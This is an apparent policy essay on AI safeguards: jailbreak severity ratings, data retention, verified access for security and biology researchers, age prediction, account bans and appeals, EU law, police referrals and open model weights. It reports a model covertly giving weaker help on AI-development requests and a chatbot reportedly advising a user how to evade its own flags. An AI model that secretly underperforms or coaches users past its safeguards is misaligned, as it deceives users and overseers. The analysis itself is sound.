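Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can learn of it. The total gives the level, but if the first score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of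 attack is CJS-4, and a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

Anthropic also applies the scale to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that does the same today is CJS-0, because the scale measures added danger and every scanner now detects the flaw.

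Under the scale, whoever wants a response to a jailbreak has to show that the jailbreak gives attackers something they don't already have. Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. But the draft doesn't specify a response for each of the other levels, or the level at which a government should take a model off the market, which was the question in June.

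The bypass Amazon reported would probably have rated CJS-0, because weaker models matched its results on fairly easy tasks. But a zero for capability gain may mean either that a jailbreak unlocks nothing new or that nobody has tried it on hard tasks, and the scoring stops in both cases. Reviewers may raise a rating at their discretion but never lower it, which helps if they suspect a problem. A better rule would allow a zero only after someone has tried the jailbreak on tasks that other models fail.

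### Keeping records instead of blocking

At Fable's launch, Anthropic also began to require 30-day retention of all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. Anthropic wants the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find and reduce false positives.

Records are valuable because several suspicious requests are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and the classifier flags 99% of an attacker's requests and 1% of anyone else's. The chance that an account belongs to an attacker is then about 1% after one flag, 50% after two, and 99% after three. A company with records could therefore answer the first flagged request and close the account after the third.

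Real flags are not independent, though. A penetration tester's ordinary work triggers the classifier all day, so three flags may show only what her job is. Waiting for more evidence also works only if the early answers do little harm. A cyberattack usually takes many steps, which gives the company time to notice. But if a single answer solves the hardest step in making a pathogen, closing the account afterwards doesn't help.

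Retention also burdens everyone, including customers who never ask about anything dangerous. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned clients that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become related concepts.

In September, Anthropic announced an alternative for large customers, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in cloud infrastructure that it controls, and by default its own staff do any human review. The customer is well placed to catch a rogue employee, but it has little reason to report its own misconduct. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention, and Anthropic is relying mainly on knowing who these customers are and on the classifiers.

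### Limits that users could not see

Fable notified users when its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology applied, but its 319-page system card disclosed another restriction that users would not be told about. When the model detected requests about developing frontier language models, such as help building systems to train them, it would deliberately give weaker help. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

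AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called losing access in an underhand way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought such "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

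Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using Fable through its API would also get a reason.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's practical reason for choosing secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and launch it sooner, with "very few false positives".

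That may well be true, but the users who could have reported false positives did not know about the restriction. They would have blamed their own question or concluded that Fable was bad at the task, so Anthropic would have heard few complaints even if its estimate had been badly wrong. Anthropic also stood to benefit from slowing its competitors, which gave it a reason to overestimate *H*. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

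### What applicants have to show

Anthropic blocks penetration testers because it can't tell them from attackers, and the obvious remedy is to let them prove who they are. At first, Anthropic chose the defenders itself, giving an early version of Mythos in April 2026 to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. By June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told the outlet that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

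Anthropic and OpenAI now take applications for access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and, according to OpenAI, has two levels. OpenAI has a separate form for biologists, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

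| Level of access | Who can apply | What applicants must show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, a description of their security work, basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also a record of security testing, background checks and tighter account security |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Also authority to test critical systems, and work that Red Team Access does not allow |
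| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: identity, an age of at least 18, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, a purpose that fits the institution's mission, controls against misuse by staff |

The companies decide which users get access. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access, which covers tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. It also developed the Life Sciences Verification Program, its programme for biologists, with the government.

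This evidence doesn't prove what an applicant intends to do, but requiring it makes attackers much rarer among approved users. If the share of malicious requests falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the same classifier is justified only if *H* is about 10,000 times *B*, as in the biology example. *B* is also larger for these users, because blocks interrupt their main work. The security keys and other controls address a separate risk, that someone could steal an honest applicant's account.

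### Who is shut out

Independent researchers can apply for only some levels of access. Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos, but not for Red Team Access, even if they do the same work as a company's testers. OpenAI lets them apply for Daybreak Blue, but its strongest models, including Astra, keep their standard safeguards at that level. A researcher who passes every check open to individuals can therefore still get the same refusals from Astra as an unvetted user.

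Small firms can get Red Team Access if they have a public record, and one recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the CVE catalogue can be enough. Without that or a similar credential, a firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. A new firm founded by two excellent testers without such a credential would not qualify, although it may be no more dangerous than an established one.

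Foreign organisations have had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which was available only to US organisations at its launch in September. The October rules accept national identity cards, which the United States does not issue, so foreigners can evidently apply. But a European grid operator that needs Specialized Access has to accept a review involving the US government, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

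A hospital with no testers of its own depends on a security firm, which needs separate approval from Anthropic to use Mythos for clients. The hospital receives the firm's finished work and never prompts the model itself. This keeps direct access to a small number of people, but the organisations with the weakest defences are the most likely to need an intermediary.

### Refusals without reasons

OpenAI says that if it turns an individual down, its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants may try again. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue users after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised for what it called "our error", but told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval, so they had to prove their case again.

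In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher says he could not get access even though the outside company that checks identities had confirmed his. Anthropic had approved him instantly, and OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team. OpenAI's support staff replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals". This is one person's account. He may have caused the problem by first applying as an organisation, but neither he nor the support staff could find out whether he had.

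Anthropic is somewhat more forgiving. It emails applicants a decision or a request for more information, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. Anthropic also mentions appeals in its explanation of identity checks. But it does not promise to give reasons, and it reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

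A company may be justified in withholding some of its reasons for rejecting an applicant, because an impostor who learns which check failed can prepare a better forgery. That doesn't justify withholding all of them, since telling an applicant that the name on a certificate didn't match, or that the application was the wrong type, wouldn't help an impostor much. If the reason is sensitive, a second employee could review the decision. Without a reason or a review, an honest applicant is in much the same position as Anthropic was in June, when it had to satisfy Commerce without knowing the standard.

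Under OpenAI's cybersecurity terms, approved organisations must also cover third-party claims arising from use that breaks the rules, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. This gives a large company a strong reason to supervise its staff. A small firm has the same reason in theory, but it couldn't pay the claims from a major attack, and an honest owner may decide that access isn't worth the risk of bankruptcy.

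## Age estimates and account bans: when users must disprove a suspicion

Security professionals who want stronger tools know that they will have to prove they qualify. Most people get ordinary access to ChatGPT or Claude without proving anything, unless the company suspects that they are too young or breaking its rules. That suspicion often begins with an automated system that users cannot inspect.

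### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, its model considers how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they have stated. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. Someone who gives an adult date of birth can still be classified as under 18. Predictions can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for a year may lose access to it.

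When the system can't reliably estimate a user's age, it takes the more cautious option, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar*. The user therefore gets the version for under-18s, which OpenAI relaunched in August as ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. It also limits graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting.

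An adult can get the full version back by sending a live selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. Persona's requirements vary by country, and in Italy it may ask for both. Persona tells OpenAI the user's date of birth or estimated age but does not pass on the selfie or document, which it deletes within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

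In most countries, an adult who doesn't verify their age can keep using the teen version. In Italy, OpenAI gives customers 60 days to verify their age, then disables their accounts until they do, so an adult who can't prove their age can lose the whole service.

### Minors treated as adults, and adults treated as minors

OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect", but its help page gives no error rates. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in teen mode but did not establish how often this happens.

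An invented example shows how the missing numbers would affect the choice of cut-off. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors. With a strict cut-off, the system identifies 80 of them and mistakes 45 of the 900 adults for minors. With a more cautious one, it identifies 95 minors and mistakes 180 adults. The cautious setting protects 15 more minors and restricts 135 more adults, or nine adults for each minor. It is the better choice if treating a minor as an adult (*H*) is more than nine times as bad as treating an adult as a minor (*B*).

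*B* is often small, because an adult can either accept the teen version or prove her age. Someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may never notice the difference. A novelist who writes violent scenes will notice, but can send a selfie. The loss is greatest for an adult who looks young and has no accepted identity document, because she cannot prove her age.

OpenAI is also more likely to hear about adults it mistook for minors than about minors it mistook for adults. Every adult who verifies her age tells the company that it made a mistake, but a 15-year-old with the adult version has no reason to complain. If OpenAI adjusted the system only in response to complaints, it would gradually let more minors through. It also has a financial reason to let them through, since it shows no ads in accounts that it predicts belong to minors. OpenAI could measure both errors by testing the system on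 accounts whose owners' ages it already knows, and could publish the results without revealing how the system works.

Child-safety advocates want more than an accurate estimate. After OpenAI announced plans to let verified adults create erotica, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argued that age verification was urgently needed. Allowing adults more content increases *H*, because a minor who passes as an adult gets that content too.

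Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about technology, tested whether the teen version protects the teenagers who do get it. On an account linked to a parent's, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes, and ChatGPT sent the parent no alert. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also produced no alerts. Better age prediction wouldn't have fixed the missing alerts. If the teen version prevents only half the harm, the cautious cut-off in the example is justified only when *H* is more than 18 times *B*.

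Fowler wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes these problems. That would protect teenagers from a product that failed some serious tests, but it would also make each mistake about an adult much worse. In the example, the 180 adults would lose ChatGPT altogether unless they proved their age, which for many would mean handing over their documents.

Age prediction raises a privacy objection even before anyone asks for a document, because OpenAI analyses what adults talk about and at what hours in order to find minors. An adult who objects can stop this analysis by verifying her age with Persona, if OpenAI offers verification for her account, but she then has to give up one kind of private information to protect another. TechRadar reported that users worried about having to sacrifice privacy to correct OpenAI's mistake. Deleting the verification data within seven days reduces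 the risk of a leak, but users have to trust Persona to do it.

Outside Italy, the current arrangement seems a reasonable compromise because adults can refuse to identify themselves and still use most of ChatGPT. The case for it would be much stronger if OpenAI published the error rates.

### From an automated flag to a ban

A ban takes away much more than the teen version does. Anthropic looks for violations using versions of Claude as classifiers, each trained or instructed to detect a particular kind of misuse during a conversation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It may then warn the user, or suspend or close the account. The grounds listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeated violations of its usage policy and creating an account from an unsupported location. A banned user can log in to reach an appeal form, and Anthropic's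 Safeguards team can then investigate.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes more of the steps before a ban. It says that after an automated flag, trained staff look at the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation justifies a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately and may ban the same person's other accounts.

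OpenAI says the notice should contain the reason for the account closure and a link to appeal. But in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons".

The burden of persuasion moves to the user when OpenAI bans an account. Before a ban, OpenAI's staff have to find a violation, and they presumably leave an account open if they are unsure. After a ban, the user has to explain why it was a mistake, and the account presumably stays closed if staff are unsure. If a reviewer bans someone too hastily, that person's account can therefore stay closed on the same evidence that would have left another user's account open.

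### What Anthropic's figures reveal

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic reversed 0.37% of all bans.

These percentages don't measure the share of bans that were wrong, and Anthropic's figures are consistent with a wide range of shares. Suppose Anthropic recognises 80% of good appeals. If half of all wrongly banned users appeal, the 42,000 reversals imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of the total. If only one in 20 appeals, they imply about 1.05 million, or 9.2%.

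Banned users have many reasons not to appeal. A student who used Claude twice may just switch to another chatbot, and someone who doesn't know what she did wrong may not know what to write. A spammer with 1,000 accounts adds 1,000 bans to the total and probably won't appeal any of them, so a low appeal rate could also mean that most banned accounts belong to spammers like this.

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled from late 2025 to early 2026. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to figures collected by No AI Lockout, a user campaign for better appeals. That is a success rate of 3.3%, down from 4.2% in the second half of 2024, based on the counts in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). By early 2026, bans and appeals had both risen about eightfold, while reversals had risen about 25-fold.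 Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at admitting them. The totals are consistent with either explanation, but the two have opposite implications for how much users should trust a ban.

Maynard calculated in *DSA appeals* that online services reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints with a known outcome that they reported under European rules for the second half of 2025. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Google received most of these complaints, and many presumably concerned a single post rather than a whole account. Anthropic's lower reversal rate could mean that its bans were more accurate or that its reviewers were harder to persuade, and this comparison doesn't show which.

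Anthropic could estimate how many of its bans are wrong by having staff who did not make the original decisions review a random sample of 1,000. If they judged 20 of them wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, with a margin of roughly one percentage point. This would be a small effort for a company that handled 398,000 appeals in six months.

Anthropic publishes its totals. No AI Lockout says in *Public Data. Public Sources* that it found no comparable table from OpenAI, although OpenAI reports some figures on European complaints in its legal filings.

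### Whether reasons help evaders

When a user appeals a ban, the company has the conversations, the classifier's result and the reviewer's notes. The user knows why she asked her questions, but may not know which one caused the ban. Each side has evidence the other needs, and only the company can begin the exchange.

*Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, shows what can happen when a user isn't told which conversation led to a ban. The poster recruits staff for cybersecurity companies and says that OpenAI banned him for "Cyber Abuse". He believes he was banned because he pasted in the CVs of people applying to test companies' defences, which would naturally mention hacking. OpenAI rejected his appeal with a standard message and told him that it would not consider another. Nobody has verified his claims, and his guess about the cause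 may be wrong. But if OpenAI had identified the conversation, he could have sent the job advertisement in his defence.

As with rejected applicants for stronger tools, the fear of evasion justifies withholding only some reasons. It justifies OpenAI keeping secret which phrase triggered its classifier, because people could avoid that phrase next time. It doesn't justify withholding the name of the rule or the date of the conversation, because a person who asked for help with an attack already knows what he asked. Those details mostly help people who don't know what they are accused of.

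Organised evaders can also learn a lot from bans that come without reasons. Someone with 20 accounts can try a different trick on each, and if Anthropic closes seven, he knows which tricks it detects. A person with one account and 300 ordinary conversations learns almost nothing from an unexplained ban, so withholding reasons hurts her more than the evader. A company should normally tell a banned user which rule and conversation led to the ban and whether an automated system made the decision, while keeping its detection methods secret. An exception makes sense when a notice would warn someone about a police investigation.

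### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar rule. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If such a service suspends an account because the user's content was illegal or broke its terms, it must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the company relied on, and whether it used automated means. The company doesn't have to reveal how its classifier works.

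Article 20 applies to *online platforms*, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. They must accept complaints about these decisions free of charge for at least six months, and they can't decide those complaints by automated means alone. The user still carries much of the burden, because the platform has to reverse its decision only when the complaint contains sufficient grounds. A user who received a vague statement of reasons will find it hard to supply those grounds.

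Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, needs to see the disputed content before it can judge a case. When platforms didn't provide the content, it began issuing "default decisions" in the user's favour, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). This places a burden of production on the platform, which loses if it withholds the content, even if the user did break the rules.

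The penalty is weak, however, because the rulings aren't binding, as Match Group's *European Union Digital Services Act (DSA) Dispute Resolution Options* explains to users of its dating apps. A platform can lose by default and still leave the account closed. By May 2026, Appeals Centre Europe was issuing a large number of default decisions and getting messages every week from frustrated users. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) called on platforms to send the centre the content and to ensure that users can challenge account suspensions. Users can also complain to their national regulator, which has more power over the platform.

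These rules don't fit chatbots well. A private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't reach the public, so a company can argue that its chat service is not an online platform and that Articles 20 and 21 don't apply. The case for exemption from Article 17 is weaker, because a chatbot that saves conversations stores information for its users. The case for exemption is weakest for features such as OpenAI's public catalogue of custom chatbots, which are much closer to ordinary platforms.

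On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings additional duties from January 2027. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" and that the status of its chat function remains unsettled.

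ChatGPT's designation as a search engine requires OpenAI to assess risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The designation doesn't give banned users the right to a complaint procedure or outside dispute settlement, because those rights apply to online platforms and the designation doesn't make ChatGPT an online platform.

OpenAI already accepts some of these duties. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and its search feature, and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, and reported well below 45 million EU users in 2025. If either company bans a European user over a private conversation, the user may therefore get reasons and a review, but can't be sure of a legal right to both.

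Articles 17 and 20 of the DSA concern restrictions based on a user's content, so they probably don't help an adult whom OpenAI has mistaken for a teenager, or someone whose account Anthropic closed because of her location.

### Enough evidence for a ban, but not for the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and staff considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government after the shooting that staff had found a violation of the usage policy but no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

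About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the case, and some disagreed with the decision and wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson. Edelson also reports OpenAI's explanation that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

It is reasonable to require more evidence for a police referral than for a ban, because a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to an innocent person's home, while a mistaken ban only takes away access to a chatbot. But a correct referral can prevent much more harm than a ban. The ban did little to stop this attacker, who opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

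Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI bans 10,000 people a year for violent content and one of them will carry out an attack that a police visit would prevent. Reporting all of them to the police would be justified only if the attack were at least about 10,000 times as bad as a needless visit. Many people would accept that ratio when eight lives are at stake, but the police could not properly investigate 10,000 reports. If OpenAI's staff can narrow the list to 500 people without losing the attacker, the necessary ratio falls to about 500.

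Imminence was a poor criterion for narrowing the list. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so OpenAI's staff may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. They also had only part of the evidence, since the police can find out whether someone owns guns or has threatened a neighbour, and a chatbot company usually can't. Making a referral is therefore more like meeting a burden of production than a burden of persuasion. OpenAI needs enough evidence to justify a closer look, and the police can decide whether the danger is real.

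OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring cases to police. A case must still present an "imminent and credible risk", but it can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

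OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before her letter, apparently before the shooting. Lowering the threshold for new cases doesn't affect accounts banned earlier unless someone reopens those cases. The office of Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in a statement that by September OpenAI had reviewed past cases (Narcity, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). The office considered it too early to call OpenAI's measures sufficient.

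The same article relays allegations about the second account from Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had advised the attacker to present violent scenarios as fiction to avoid another flag. If that is true, the most useful help with evasion came from the chatbot itself, which makes it harder to justify withholding reasons from banned users for fear that they might learn to evade detection.

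Outsiders can't determine from one tragedy where the threshold for police referrals should be. They would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without telling the police, and what happened afterwards. Solomon complained in April that the government didn't understand "what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold", according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was then still negotiating over what OpenAI would show it.

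British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for a separate investigation. In October, OpenAI asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The provincial government and survivors are also suing OpenAI for negligence. They will need evidence about what the company knew in June 2025. OpenAI holds most of that evidence, as it does in California's suit.

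## Open model weights: restricting only on evidence of added risk

OpenAI can ban an account because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers. It loses that power over any model whose *weights* it publishes. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its answers. Anyone who downloads them can run the model in private and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back.

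A developer that wrongly withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. Suppose a company learns a month after releasing a model that the model helps attackers, and that a month of such misuse is as bad as never releasing a harmless model (*H* = *B*). If the model runs only on the company's computers, the company can withdraw it then, so restricting it in advance is better only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 50%. If the weights are public and attackers use them for two years before defences catch up, *H* is 24 times *B* and the threshold falls to 4%.

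*B* changes too, because a developer that keeps its weights private can usually still sell access to the model. People then lose only the advantages of having their own copy. A hospital can use an open model on patient records without sending them to anyone, a researcher can study its internals, and neither has to worry that the developer will alter or withdraw it. Open models also help people defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware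 gang can.

### The argument for waiting for evidence

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, made the case for default-allow in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study President Biden ordered in October 2023. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and leave developers free to publish weights in the meantime.

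There are reasons besides respect for innovation to wait for evidence before restricting open models. Outside researchers learn much of what they know about AI models by examining the internals of open ones, so NTIA feared that a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge it. People can jailbreak closed models too, so a government that restricts only open ones ought to show that they are riskier. And if other countries allow the weights to be published, NTIA wrote, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) also argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open weights distribute power, because they let other people set different limits on a model's use, which the developer of a closed model decides alone.

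NTIA would have the government consider restrictions once the added risks "substantially outweigh" the added benefits. Under the *B*/(*B* + *H*) rule, restriction is the better choice when the expected harm from release exceeds the expected loss from restriction by any amount. The word "substantially" therefore favours release, even though a wrong release, unlike a wrong restriction, cannot be undone. This might still be sensible if officials tend to exaggerate danger or would use the power to restrict to help favoured companies.

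The more serious difficulty, which NTIA acknowledged, is that evidence of danger may arrive only after someone has published the weights. NTIA proposed watching closed models for early warning, because open models usually acquire the same abilities later. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the government has until open models catch up to decide what to do about them, a period NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

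President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models and left the decision to publish with developers. By August 2026, the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reported that it did not yet cover open ones. New dangers usually appear first in closed models, so starting with them makes some sense. But this meant the government was not reviewing open models, which, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.

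### Six steps for estimating added risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating a model's marginal (added) risk and illustrate them with the example of software that finds security flaws automatically.

The first step in assessing added risk is to name the threat, including who the attackers are, since a lone hacker and a government have very different resources. The second is to look at the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had *fuzzing* tools, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. The third is to list existing defences. Companies use the same tools to find their own flaws, pay outsiders who report them, and build several layers of protection so that one flaw isn't enough to let an attacker in.

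The fourth step is to ask what risk open models add. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a company watching its users can't easily tell whether someone looking for flaws is an attacker or a defender. The fifth step is to ask how easily defences can adapt, and they note that language models had already improved a popular fuzzing tool. Finally, they state their assumptions, above all that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They conclude that the added risk was low.

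The same steps lead to the opposite conclusion about sexualised images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for those with no skill, and there were documented victims. Even so, Kapoor and colleagues would act against the images and against model versions tailored to make them, rather than try to stop the spread of the general models, many of which run on an ordinary laptop. Proof of added risk may therefore justify restricting something other than the weights.

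"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its six-step framework for assessing added risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds six of them incomplete. The paper says this doesn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to demonstrate added risk. It also warns that the framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it has no way to weigh added risk against added benefit and can't account for unforeseen dangers. A government that won't restrict a model until someone completes all six steps is imposing a burden of proof that the framework doesn't set.

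Their conclusion about software flaws is also out of date, as they expected would happen to such conclusions. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that the model helped with writing exploits and with offensive operations, and that its safeguards blocked neither. The test doesn't show that attackers have used the model successfully, but the fourth step would now need a different answer.

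### How small increases add up

Each published model becomes one of the tools people already have, which raises the baseline for judging the next release. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1%, and a government blocks a release only if it would add more than one percentage point to that chance. If ten developers publish models one after another and each adds 0.9 points, all ten releases pass and the annual chance rises to 10%.

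Something like this has happened with general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and several leading open models scored as follows on it.

| Open model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
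| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

No model in the table scores more than 3.7 points above the one before it, and the ranges of neighbouring models overlap so much that a government would struggle to prove from these scores that any single release had added anything. Yet the total rise is 9.4 points, more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability rather than danger, but tests of dangerous abilities also have wide margins of error.

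The government could instead measure every release against the original 1% and allow a total increase of three points. In the invented example, it would stop the fourth model. But if a foreign developer ignored the rule and released a model that raised the chance to 5%, the government would have to refuse every domestic model, including those that add no risk.

NTIA's definition of marginal risk uses the moving baseline, since it counts only risks beyond those of weights already published. NTIA also says that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another, but a developer that has to answer only for added risk can still distribute one. A better method is to compare the world with and without a rule that binds every developer the government can reach. If it can reach all ten, the rule prevents up to nine points of risk. If it can reach only four, and the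 other six publish anyway, the rule prevents 3.6 points and leaves the chance at 6.4%.

### When somebody else will publish an equal

Developers often reply that holding back one model achieves nothing if people can download an equally capable one. Anthropic argued similarly that weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable had done. This reply is correct if the available model really is as capable. If an equally capable model has yet to be released, restriction only delays the added risk. For example, if a model would add 0.9 points to the annual risk and a rival will publish an equally capable one in two months, holding the first model back prevents only 0.15 points.

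But the users who would have benefited also wait only two months for an equally capable model. *H* and *B* both fall to a sixth of their former size, so the threshold for restriction does not change. If an equally capable model is already available, both are close to zero, and a restriction mainly hurts the developer, which misses out on customers and influence. Officials then have good reason to spend their effort elsewhere, but there is equally good reason to doubt that publishing the model would do much for anyone except its developer.

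Restricting a closed model can keep its abilities scarce only until open models catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its earlier estimate. For cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that two recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

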